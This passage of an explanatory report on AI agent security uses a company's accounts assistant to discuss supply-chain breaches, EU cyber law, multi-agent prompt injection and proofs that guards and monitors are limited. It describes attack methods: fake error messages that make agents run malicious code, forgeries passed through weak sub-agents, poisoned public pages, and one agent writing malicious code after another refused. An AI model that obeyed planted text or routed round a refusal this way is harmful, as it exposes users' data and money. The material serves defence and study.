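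Waiting makes sense when losses are small, visible and repairable, as in the worked case, where each attack costs 2.5% of the asset. But if the first successful attack on the assistant copies the whole payroll file, the company learns which defence it needed too late to protect that file. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's private costs, though they acknowledge that insecurity harms other people. Stolen money, for example, can pay for attacks on somebody else.

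### A required minimum

That mechanism is central to a simulation of ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, simulated 5,000 defenders, 50 criminal groups and 200 insurers. In each round, each defender invests in security, buys insurance or does neither, whichever minimises its expected loss. Each criminal group then chooses 100 defenders at random and attacks those it expects to profit from, if it can afford to.

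The inputs come from real data where possible. The defenders' wealth is based on the revenues of the world's thousand largest listed companies, and the ransoms and recovery costs come from an industry survey. Organisations in that survey stopped an average of 28% of attacks before losing access to their data. Hastings and Sethumadhavan combine this figure with a typical security budget of about 1% of resources to estimate how much protection each further unit of spending buys.

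When defenders chose how much to spend on security, they lost everything in all 100 runs. Few invested early on, average protection fell almost to zero, and the criminals grew rich enough to attack well-defended firms too. Requiring everyone to spend at least 1% of their resources on security each round still ended in total loss, though most of the money went to security instead of ransoms. At 2%, average protection passed 70% within about ten rounds, before the criminals had built up much money, and the attacks stopped. The defenders kept a sizeable share of their wealth and spent less on security overall than at 1%. Minimums of 3% to 5% also stopped the attacks but wasted money.

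Insurance changed little in Hastings and Sethumadhavan's model, where it moved losses around without making attacks less profitable. When insurance was compulsory, the insurers ended about 10% richer than they began, and the defenders still lost everything. When insurers sold policies without a profit margin, more defenders bought them, but ransoms and losses stayed much the same.

Hastings and Sethumadhavan attribute the defenders' ruin to poor coordination, since each defender plays "perfectly". Perfect play here means minimising the expected loss in the next round, but a third of what a defender spends on security keeps some of its value in later rounds. Part of the 2% rule's advantage may therefore come from making short-sighted defenders invest for the future.

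The simulation also leaves out much of what matters for connected AI systems. A breach of one defender never gives attackers a way into another's system, and a single curve represents every kind of security measure. Defenders have no income, so any steady loss eventually ruins them. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let wealth grow by 1% or more per round, the defenders prospered even though their protection fell to zero. The 2% figure is therefore a poor guide to an actual budget. The simulation is more useful for showing that a minimum can protect careful firms by cutting off the income that criminals get from careless ones.

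### Minimum duties in European law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU but does not prescribe a level of spending. Most of it does not yet apply. Under *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024), the main duties start on 11 December 2027.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify the authorities of severe incidents and of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, according to *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, a page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Cyber Resilience Act gives them 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification, and they must also tell affected users. Reporting doesn't in itself increase a manufacturer's liability. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty covers products sold before the Act applies in full,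 including those the manufacturer no longer supports. In Böhme and Moore's terms, such reports should reduce uncertainty, because other firms can learn from one firm's breach which defence to buy next.

From December 2027, a firm that sells the accounts assistant as a software product will have to assess its risks and fix its vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for its expected period of use if that is shorter. The firm must also exercise "due diligence" over third-party components so that they don't compromise the product. This resembles Varian's negligence standard more than strict liability, since the duty is to take care. If the assistant is also a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, a firm that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and documents this, will also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

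The other parties have lighter duties or none under this law. It generally doesn't cover the author of a free search tool who makes no money from it, but a manufacturer who builds the tool into a product has to vet it. This shifts the duty from the author, who has little at stake, to the manufacturer, who has more.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers a model that the assistant reaches over the internet if the assistant's manufacturer designed the model, or had it designed, and the assistant needs it to work. The Act doesn't cover a cloud service that another firm developed independently, but Directive 2022/2555 covers cloud providers of medium size or larger. The company that uses the assistant has none of the manufacturer's duties, but it can demand stricter security than the law requires when it buys the assistant. If its staff later connect a free tool themselves, the duty to vet components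 doesn't appear to cover that tool, because no manufacturer integrated it.

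## Why do connections and openness make security harder?

When someone in the accounts department connects a free search tool to the assistant, the tool can exchange text with everything the assistant already uses. The company also comes to depend on the tool's author and the author's suppliers. Security can therefore get worse even if the new tool is as well made as the rest.

### Counting the links

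Each part of a system with n parts can pair with n−1 others, which makes n(n−1)/2 pairs when each is counted once. Ten parts make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If an engineer needs an hour to work out what two parts could do to each other, checking every pair takes about a week for ten parts and about two and a half years for a hundred. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) notes that each point where an agent interacts with a tool, a memory store or another agent can give attackers a new opening.

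The formula counts possible links, and a designer can allow far fewer. If an orchestrator is linked to nine other parts and those nine aren't linked to each other, the system has nine links instead of 45. That leaves fewer links to check, but every message between the nine goes through the orchestrator, and text can still get from any part to any other in at most two steps.

### Trust that passes along a chain

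A company depends on its suppliers and on their suppliers in turn. If it has ten suppliers, each of those has another ten, and each of those has ten more, the company depends on up to 1,110 firms, of which it chose ten.

In April 2026, an attacker followed a chain like this to reach customers of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. According to Vercel's incident notice (2026), the attack began with a compromise of Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one Vercel employee used. Through the tool, the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then got into Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs, often including passwords and keys. Most of those customers had probably never heard of Context.ai.

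A breach in August 2025 spread widely. Many companies had connected Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, to their customer records at Salesforce. For each connection, Drift held a token, a digital credential that lets a program act on an account without a password. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens, according to the law-firm alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

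*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's notice of the breach, describes how the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Because the tokens were valid, the thieves needed no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. They then searched the stolen records for passwords and keys that could let them break into other services. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

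In both cases, an AI product mattered because of the access people had given it, and neither notice describes anyone tricking a language model. The company's assistant has the same sort of access to the inbox, the shared files and the bank.

### The confused deputy

An attacker without stolen credentials can also get a program to use its authority on the attacker's behalf. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy and usually credit the idea to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy.

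Suppose a thief writes in an invoice that the bank rejected the last payment and gives a new account number for the supplier. The invoice reader cannot make payments, so it reports the problem to the orchestrator. The orchestrator now has the thief's request in the form of a status report from another agent, and it tries to solve the problem by paying the new account. If the payment tool checks only whether the orchestrator may make payments, it allows the transfer.

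*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this kind of attack on groups of agents built with three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT). In the simplest version, a user asks to see the contents of a file. The file contains malicious code below a fake error message, which says that the reader lacks permission and must run the file as a program to view it. The file-reading agent passes this message to the orchestrator, which asks another agent to run the file. When that agent does so, the attacker gains control of the user's computer.

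When Triedman and colleagues delivered the attack through a web page, its average success rate across models was 45% to 64%, depending on the set-up. Older prompt injections almost never worked on the same groups. Groups using the model GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user asked for it outright, and they refused 72% of the time. When the attack came through a web page, they ran the malicious code in 58% to 90% of attempts.

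These models date from 2024, so the rates describe past systems. Triedman and colleagues also compared different attacks on the same groups of agents but did not try the fake error message on an agent working alone. The experiment therefore shows that the new wording got past old safeguards, but not how much of the weakness came from having several agents.

In one run, the agent responsible for writing code refused to produce anything malicious. The file-reading agent then wrote a malicious script itself, with a comment warning people not to execute it, and a third agent executed it.

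### Safe apart, unsafe together

Engineers can check every part of a system and still miss dangers that appear only when parts are combined. A tool that can only search the payroll folder is fairly safe, and so is a tool that can only send email. An agent that has both can email the payroll to a stranger. Checking every pair of parts isn't enough either, because some dangers need three. Ten parts make 120 possible groups of three, and a hundred make 161,700.

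The standards that connect agents can create such combinations. MCP lets an agent use tools, and Agent-to-Agent lets agents pass tasks to each other. Hatami and colleagues describe a warning from earlier research about using the two together. An attacker who controls one agent can use a second agent's tools by having the first pass it a task, even if the designers had isolated the first agent from those tools.

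Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* that a group of individually secure agents can still fail if its members trust misleading messages. In one of their examples, an agent investigating a security incident misreads a pattern in a log, and other agents repeat its summary until it looks like a consensus.

Dividing a task can also hide its purpose. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to single agents and to groups, all running on GPT-4o. In one design, Magentic, the orchestrator tells a web-browsing agent to open a site or click a button without saying why, so the browsing agent is unlikely to notice that the whole task is harmful. In another, LangGraph, sub-agents get larger pieces of work, and when one refused a harmful task, the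 orchestrator gave it to another, which completed it.

Groups were not consistently worse than single agents, however. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each completed.

| Test | Single agent | Groups, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Running harmful code | 62.5% | 24.5% to 83.7% |
| Following instructions injected into a prompt | 81.5% | 70.7% to 99.0% |
| Harmful tasks on websites | 46.0% | 15.9% to 33.6% |
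| Harmful tasks using tools | 57.3% | 19.0% to 65.9% |

In 12 of the 19 comparisons, the group completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent. On the website tasks, Magentic completed twice as many as LangGraph (33.6% against 16.8%), which fits the idea that dividing a task into small orders hides the harm. But the single agent, which saw the whole task, completed 46%. Splitting up a task removes context, but it also adds agents that might refuse. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the design. In most of these tests the user wanted the harm done, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks in which a stranger plants text in somebody else's system.

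### One supplier, many victims

Suppose 1,000 companies each rely on a software package that has a 1% chance per year of carrying malicious code. If every company uses a different package, about ten get hit in a typical year. If they all use the same one, none get hit in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 get hit in the other. The average is ten a year either way. But an attacker who breaks into the shared package can reach all 1,000 companies at once, so attackers will work harder on it and the chance will probably rise above 1%.

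LiteLLM, a shared package of this kind, is a free, open-source program that gives other software a single way to reach more than a hundred language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers put two malicious versions on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. The versions searched each computer for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the packages were live for about 40 minutes, but it told anyone who had installed LiteLLM in a window of more than five hours to check. Some victims had never chosen LiteLLM, but had installed an agent framework or an MCP server that installed it for them. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* (August 2026) reports that two security firms later put the number of organisations that lost credentials at more than 2,500. A researcher found that some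 of the stolen keys still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

The attackers had got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three causes. Every step of the automated build shared one environment, that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases, and LiteLLM had not fixed which version of Trivy it used. When attackers corrupted Trivy, LiteLLM's system ran the corrupted version and exposed the passwords to it. Adding a security product also adds a supplier, which the usual calculations about layers of defence leave out.

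In May, LiteLLM staff accidentally published a file containing the master key to the firm's platform for running agents. They quickly noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that an attacker used the key to enter the platform in October, seven months after the previous incident. The agents there had a token for proposing code changes. It belonged to the account that owned all the organisation's code, and nobody had restricted it to what the agents needed.

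A release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the firm had relaxed the rule so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used the agents' stolen token to steal tokens from two engineers, then started the malicious release as one and approved it as the other. Stealing the agents' token was therefore enough to defeat the two-person rule.

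### A strong orchestrator with a weak reader

The company's assistant gives long invoices to a cheaper model. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested this arrangement in two widely used coding agents that can hand work to sub-agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Wang and Mannby invented 180 facts, such as who had designed a certain treaty, so that no model could know the answers from its training. The agents had to search a store of files to choose between two possible answers. One file held a genuine record with the right answer, and Wang and Mannby planted forged material supporting the wrong one. Each forgery had two flaws a careful reader could notice. It was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that appeared on every genuine record. An answer counted as an error only if the agent got the question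 right without the forgery and wrong with it.

One forgery was a note from a senior archivist claiming that people had misread the record. Another was a notice of correction, and in a third, several later sources repeated the false answer. The fourth combined all three in five documents. In Claude Code, the strong model was Opus 5 and the weak one was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the strong model was GPT-5.6-sol and the weak one was GPT-5.6-terra. The table gives errors out of 180, with a dash where Wang and Mannby did not run the test.

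| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Strong model using a weak reader | Strong model using an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |
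| Codex, five documents | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, repeated sources | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The first three rows show the main result. A strong model almost never accepted the forgery when it read the files itself, but it often did when it relied on a weaker model's report. Delegation by itself did no harm. In either product, delegating caused no errors when the store held no forgery, and at most one when the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator. In a simple system that Wang and Mannby built, three strong orchestrators made no errors in 540 runs when working alone, 11 in 540 with equally strong sub-agents, and 553 in 900 with weaker ones.

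The abstract emphasises that strong models alone almost never failed, but they did worse in the lower rows. Codex's strong model accepted the correction notice 172 times out of 180 with no sub-agent involved. When Wang and Mannby removed the notice's two flaws, the strong models in both products accepted it almost every time. A weak reader therefore does harm when a forgery would fool a careless reader but not a careful one. If a thief sends the company a flawless letter about a change of bank account, a better model won't help, and somebody has to telephone the supplier to check.

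Wang and Mannby could read the sub-agents' reports in Claude Code, which give some idea of what went wrong. When the strong model opened the five-document forgery itself, it mentioned the missing reference details in all 180 runs. The weak model's reports mentioned them in only 96 of 180. When the report left them out, 54 of 84 runs ended in error, compared with 21 of 96 when it included them. Losing this warning may be only part of the explanation, because with the archivist's note, reports that kept the warning led to errors about as often as those that didn't.

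The strong model also checked less when it delegated, taking 3.2 steps with tools instead of 6.3. Wang and Mannby suspect that delegation removes the occasion to check, but they haven't tested this directly.

In a separate comparison, models accepted a false report more often when it arrived as a sub-agent's result (85% of the time) than when the same text arrived as a message from a fellow agent (46%).

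### Testing the claim about the weakest agent

Wang and Mannby's results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that a system of agents is "only as safe as its weakest link". On the five-document forgery, the group made 75 errors while its weak member made 136 alone, so the group was much safer than its weakest agent. Either the strong model rejected some bad reports, or the weak model was better at summarising files than at choosing an answer. On the archivist's note, the group's results were closer to the weak model's, with 20 errors against 22 in Claude Code and 44 against 58 in Codex.

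The group and the weak model often failed on different facts. On the five-document forgery, the group failed on 57 of the 136 facts the weak model got wrong, almost exactly the number expected by chance, and on 18 the weak model got right. Some of this difference is noise, since repeated runs on the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

It is also hard to tell which agent is weakest. In a simulated test of 18 models, a forged document fooled Opus 5 in 91% of cases and Haiku 4.5 in 26%. When another agent asserted the wrong answer without a document, Opus 5 never accepted it, while Haiku 4.5 did 28% of the time. Across all 18 models, those that were better at resisting one attack tended to be worse at resisting the other. A company that ranks models on one attack might therefore choose a model that is vulnerable to another.

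The conditions of the experiment limit the claim further. Wang and Mannby forced the strong model to delegate by removing its file tools in Claude Code and by instructing it to delegate in Codex. The makers of both products recommend sub-agents for searching many files, but without these constraints the strong model may sometimes read the crucial file directly. In every setting where Wang and Mannby tried forgeries that contained an explicit instruction, the usual form of prompt injection, the agents resisted them. The effect appeared in smaller tests on an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, but not in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a single search.

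The other two experiments on groups had contrasting results. Arora and colleagues' groups were often safer than a single agent running on the same model. Triedman and colleagues' groups ran malicious code that their models refused to run when asked directly. A group may therefore do better or worse than its weakest member, depending on what the agents pass to each other and who can check it. Similarly, Wang and Mannby say that an agent's access to the original evidence when it decides best predicts whether it will be fooled. Their results support this claim better than the one in their paper's title.

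Access to evidence also explains what happened when Wang and Mannby lengthened the chain. In a simulation, an attacker misled one agent, which then reported its conclusion to a second. The second agent saw only this report, not the attack or the source. Five different models played the second agent, and they repeated the first agent's error in 751 of the 757 trials in which it had been fooled. When the researchers gave the second agent the source, it made no errors in 780 trials.

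The same remedy helped in a real product. Three simple changes each reduced errors against the five-document forgery or others like it. Errors fell from 15 in 40 runs to 3 when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, to 1 when a checking agent was told that the files might be unreliable, and to 0 when the orchestrator read the record itself. With only 40 runs each, these results don't show which change is best, and attackers had no chance to adapt. The company could easily adopt the last change by having the orchestrator open the page with the bank details before it pays, while the cheap model still reads the forty attachments.

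### Open to strangers

Attackers need almost no effort to reach an agent that accepts text from anybody. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that search the web and write reports. They found that the agents kept returning to the same pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which the public can edit or add to. Because many reports relied on the same page, adding as few as 13 words to it could be enough for an attacker's text to appear as a citation in 38% to 51% of reports on a topic.

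The agents could avoid this by ignoring pages written by the public, but Zhang and colleagues found that doing so made the reports worse. Simple programs for spotting unusual text didn't reliably catch the attack. Because the pages are open to the public, honest readers can correct a bad one, but an agent may already have read it. The accounts department has a similar problem, because it can't stop reading suppliers' mail. It could ask suppliers to enter amounts and account numbers in a form, which would leave a thief much less room for persuasive text.

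### Open to other firms' tools

The Vercel and Drift breaches are a reason not to connect outside tools freely. Every connection adds a supplier, which usually holds a credential that works without anyone monitoring its use.

The argument for openness is that a company can disconnect a tool and use another. A standard such as MCP makes this easier because the replacement connects in the same way. A firm that buys everything from one vendor has fewer suppliers to check, but finds it harder to leave if that vendor is careless. Connections can also be cut quickly when one party controls them. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token for Salesforce at once, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store, but the thefts had already been going on for twelve days.

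### Open code and open weights

Publishing code lets attackers study it for flaws and exploit mistakes that would be harmless if the code were private. For example, LiteLLM's master key leaked because staff put it in a public repository.

Defenders gain from the same access, whereas customers of a closed product have to wait for the vendor to investigate. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared its earlier packages with the public code to confirm that nobody had tampered with them, and published digital fingerprints so that users could check their own copies. An outsider contributed programs that searched a company's systems for the bad versions. In October, a researcher at the security firm Upwind reported the malicious release less than half an hour after it appeared, and PyPI blocked it about an hour and a quarter later.

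Public code helps defenders before an attack only if somebody inspects it, and inspecting it would not have revealed either break-in. In March, the attackers uploaded their packages directly to PyPI and did not change LiteLLM's main code, so anyone who installed from the public code that day was safe.

Fixing flaws quickly also conflicts with being cautious about updates. LiteLLM's official ready-made installation avoided the March attack because it used fixed versions of its components, while people who automatically installed the newest version got the malicious one. Dholakia and Jaff now plan to wait before adopting new versions of other people's packages. But a firm that waits a week in case a release turns out to be malicious also delays fixes for known flaws by a week.

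Open weights let attackers practise in private. If the company's invoice reader runs on a published model, a thief can download the same model, try thousands of invoices on it, and send the company only the one that worked. A rule that blocks senders after twenty suspicious emails does little against that. The company can run the same tests on its own copy, retrain it on the invoices that fool it, and keep using a version it has tested for as long as it likes. Inspecting the weights reveals much less than reading code does, so the company's advantage depends mostly on testing more thoroughly than the thief.

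## Can any defence guarantee that an AI system is safe from attack?

Even if the company tests its model more thoroughly than the thief does, it will find only the flaws that somebody thought to test for. For some rules, no program can check everything the assistant reads or writes without ever being wrong, a limit that goes back to the mathematics of the 1930s.

### A virus that consults the virus detector

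In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Cohen (1984) had already shown, in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, that no program can identify every virus without making mistakes.

The proof starts by supposing that a perfect virus detector exists. An attacker could then write a program that runs the detector on the program's own code, infects other programs if the detector labels it harmless, and infects nothing if the detector labels it a virus. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

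This leaves room for detectors that sometimes err. Cohen pointed out that defenders can build a scheme to detect any particular virus, but that attackers can then build a virus that evades that scheme. Users might accept a detector that flags some harmless programs and misses some viruses, as long as it catches many. The only policy Cohen considered provably safe in 1987 was isolation, which is "unacceptable if we wish to benefit from the work of others". The company could likewise protect its assistant by never letting it read a supplier's email.

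### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the problem from viruses to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it behaves that way. The theorem doesn't cover questions about how a program is written, such as whether its text contains a certain word, and those are often easy to answer.

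The proof relies on Turing's discovery that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Given any program, one can build a new program that runs the old one silently and then, if the old one stops, does something forbidden. The new program breaks the rule only if the old one stops. A perfect checker for the rule could therefore tell whether any program stops, so no such checker can exist.

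Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program will never open the safe, but nobody has proved the conjecture. Nobody can therefore be certain whether the program is safe, even after reading all of its code.

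Running such a program would eventually expose any violation, but no amount of running can show that it is safe. Checking that a program keeps a secret is harder still. Suppose a program's published report must be the same whichever of two secret memos it has read. Two reports that match so far may differ in the next line. If one report stops before the other, an observer can't tell whether it is finished or the program is just slow. Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm every violation of this rule, and that none can confirm every program that follows it.

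Real systems limit how long a program may run, which makes the question answerable, since a checker can run the program for that long and observe what it does. But a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, as Cohen's virus does, so a checker that finishes before the time limit will be wrong about that program. An infallible checker therefore can't, in the worst case, be much faster than running the program in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do no harm. A short test usually gave the right answer in Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, but the difficulty comes from programs deliberately designed to defeat the checker.

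### When a perfect guard exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, apply this mathematics to guards on the output of language models. They treat a policy as a set B of forbidden outputs. The policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a given string of text is in B. A guard receives the prompt and the output, and must always block or pass the output. It is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A guard can easily achieve soundness alone by blocking everything.

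Their Theorem 1 shows that a model that can produce every finite string has an exact guard if and only if the policy is decidable.

One half of the proof is straightforward. If an algorithm decides the policy, the guard can run it on each output and block any that are in B.

For the other half, suppose that an exact guard exists. It can be used to decide whether any string w is in B, but it needs a prompt to go with w. The model's output depends on a prompt u and a random seed r, so one can find a prompt by running the model on every pair (u, r) in a fixed order until it produces w. The search must end because the model can produce every string. Given w and that prompt, the guard blocks w if w is in B and passes it otherwise, because the guard is exact. This procedure always finishes with the right answer, so the policy is decidable.

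If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard made only finitely many errors, listing them in a table and reversing its answer for each would give an algorithm that decides the policy. A sound guard never allows a forbidden output, so its errors must consist of blocking infinitely many permitted ones.

A guard can check every output for banned phrases, but by Rice's theorem it cannot always determine whether a program would do harm when run. Nor can it reliably tell false statements of arithmetic from true ones. Using a language model as the guard doesn't remove these limits, and neither does randomness, since a guard that tosses coins is still wrong at least half the time on some output. Amer and colleagues also prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many outputs, no algorithm can determine for every guard, from its code, whether it is sound,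 though an engineer can still prove that a particular guard is.

The theorem is less relevant to prompt injection than one might expect. Amer and colleagues consider messages that are harmful because of what the recipient does in response, but they assume the recipient carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They point out that an agent reading documents does not meet this assumption.

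### Errors that may never matter

A real model has a maximum output length, so it can produce only finitely many strings. An exact guard therefore exists in principle, if only as a table recording whether each output is allowed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, the table would need about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries. The theorem doesn't rule out a smaller exact guard for a particular system. But if the policy is undecidable in general, no algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit.

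A guard can make infinitely many errors and still err very rarely. If a finite collection of outputs covers 99.9% of what a model produces in ordinary use, a guard that passes only the permitted outputs in that collection never lets a forbidden one through and blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. The same method works for any share below 100%. Amer and colleagues conclude that the theorem puts no lower limit on a guard's average error, although no single algorithm can build such guards for every collection.

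Attackers, however, will aim for the rare cases that remain. Suppose 1% of uses come from attackers, 5% of those get something forbidden past the guard, and each success costs the company at least €5,000. The expected loss is at least 0.01 × 0.05 × €5,000 = €2.50 per use, no matter how well the guard handles honest users' requests. This calculation also holds for decidable policies.

Blocking more does not always make a system safer. A guard that stops every email mentioning a change of bank details would also stop a supplier's warning that thieves have taken over its account.

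### Rules about actions

Monitoring a program is easier than judging it in advance, because a monitor can wait until the program is about to act. It can let the Goldbach program search indefinitely and stop it only if it tries to access the safe. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. If the rule is a list of forbidden actions, the algorithm only has to compare the next action with the list. But the list must be precise, and the monitor must see every action and be able to stop it.

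The difficulty returns when an action is harmful because of what the delivered content means. If the rule forbids emailing misleading documents, the monitor has to judge the text of each document the assistant is about to email, which is no easier for the monitor than for a guard.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works through rules for an assistant that, much like the company's, sends email and makes payments. The table adapts those rules and adds the approved list.

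| Rule | What a monitor must know | Can it enforce the rule exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only accounts on the approved list | The account number | Yes |
| Pay no supplier more than a fixed sum per day | The amount and a running total | Yes |
| Send nothing once the clerk has withdrawn permission | Whether that has happened | Yes |
| Send no personal data to unapproved addresses | What the text means | Only as well as it can judge the text |
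| Follow every payment with a confirmation, sooner or later | The future | No |

The last rule fails because the monitor can't reverse a payment if no confirmation follows, and blocking payments in advance would also stop legitimate ones.

For the rule about personal data, Ray shows that the information available to a monitor determines the best possible trade-off between false alarms and missed violations. Combining several judges can't improve that trade-off unless they add new information. This result assumes that blocking one action doesn't change what the agent tries next, but it often will.

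Guarantees against prompt injection are also possible if the agent's abilities are limited. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof for agents that fix their plan in advance and permanently lose their exploitable tools once they read untrusted text.

### A filter cheaper than the model

Companies want a filter that uses much less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such a filter can fail completely. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they construct a model and a source of harmful prompts for it. No filter that runs significantly faster than this model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

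The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to set but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. One kind squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Starting from 2, with n = 77 and ten squarings, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Whoever set the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The setter can replace that exponent with 4, its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut saves little here, but with a billion squarings and very large primes it saves nearly all the work.

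In the construction, the attacker encrypts a harmful request using the solution to a puzzle as the key, then hides the encrypted request in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and decrypt the request, but a faster filter does not, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The model in this proof looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour may be contrived. They show that such a model can exist, but not that any model on sale behaves this way. They also note that flaws in cryptography that first looked artificial have later caused real losses. In 2016, for example, attackers used a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and move digital money) to steal over $60 million.

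This first theorem does not apply to slower filters, but Ball and colleagues prove others. If the model secretly cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a key, no efficient filter can spot the harmful prompts, even one slower than the model. They also construct cases where no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs, although in those cases they define "harmful" to suit the proof.

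They conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. That seems right as a general statement about models nobody can inspect, because a buyer can't rule out that a model is of the constructed kind. But this doesn't show that filters do badly on the models people use. The company's approved list isn't affected, since it doesn't depend on reading the prompt.

### The defence trilemma

Some defences rewrite a prompt before the model sees it, instead of blocking it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) call these defences wrappers and prove that no wrapper can simultaneously be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), preserve utility (safe prompts stay unchanged) and be complete (every result is safe). They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

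A simple case places every prompt on a line from 0 to 1 according to how dangerous it is, and counts those below 0.5 as safe. The wrapper has to leave every safe prompt unchanged, including those very close to 0.5, such as 0.4999. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is unsafe. The general proof replaces the line with any space that is in one piece.

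A defender can avoid the theorem's limit by using a discontinuous wrapper. For example, a wrapper that leaves values below 0.5 unchanged and maps all others to 0 is complete and preserves utility. Ordinary filters do roughly this when they answer a suspicious prompt with a standard refusal. Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't cover blocklists, output filters, changes in training or human review.

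The researchers placed prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid by how indirect each was and how much it invoked authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. A discontinuous rule that could move prompts far enough across the grid left no unsafe cells, but it isn't a practical defence because it used danger scores the researchers had already measured.

The basic theorem also doesn't establish that much harm will occur, since it shows only that some prompt exactly on the threshold gets through. If the model responds to that prompt with a polite refusal, nothing bad happens. A stronger version shows that a whole region of prompts remains unsafe, but only where the danger rises steeply enough near the threshold. For someone choosing defences, this is probably the least useful of the impossibility results. Continuity is also a strange assumption for text, since "pay this invoice" and "don't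 pay this invoice" differ by one word.

### No line between data and instructions

These theorems depend very little on how a language model works, but David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes an argument that depends entirely on it. The argument starts from a comparison with SQL injection.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the user's text separately. The database treats that text as data, even if it looks like a command.

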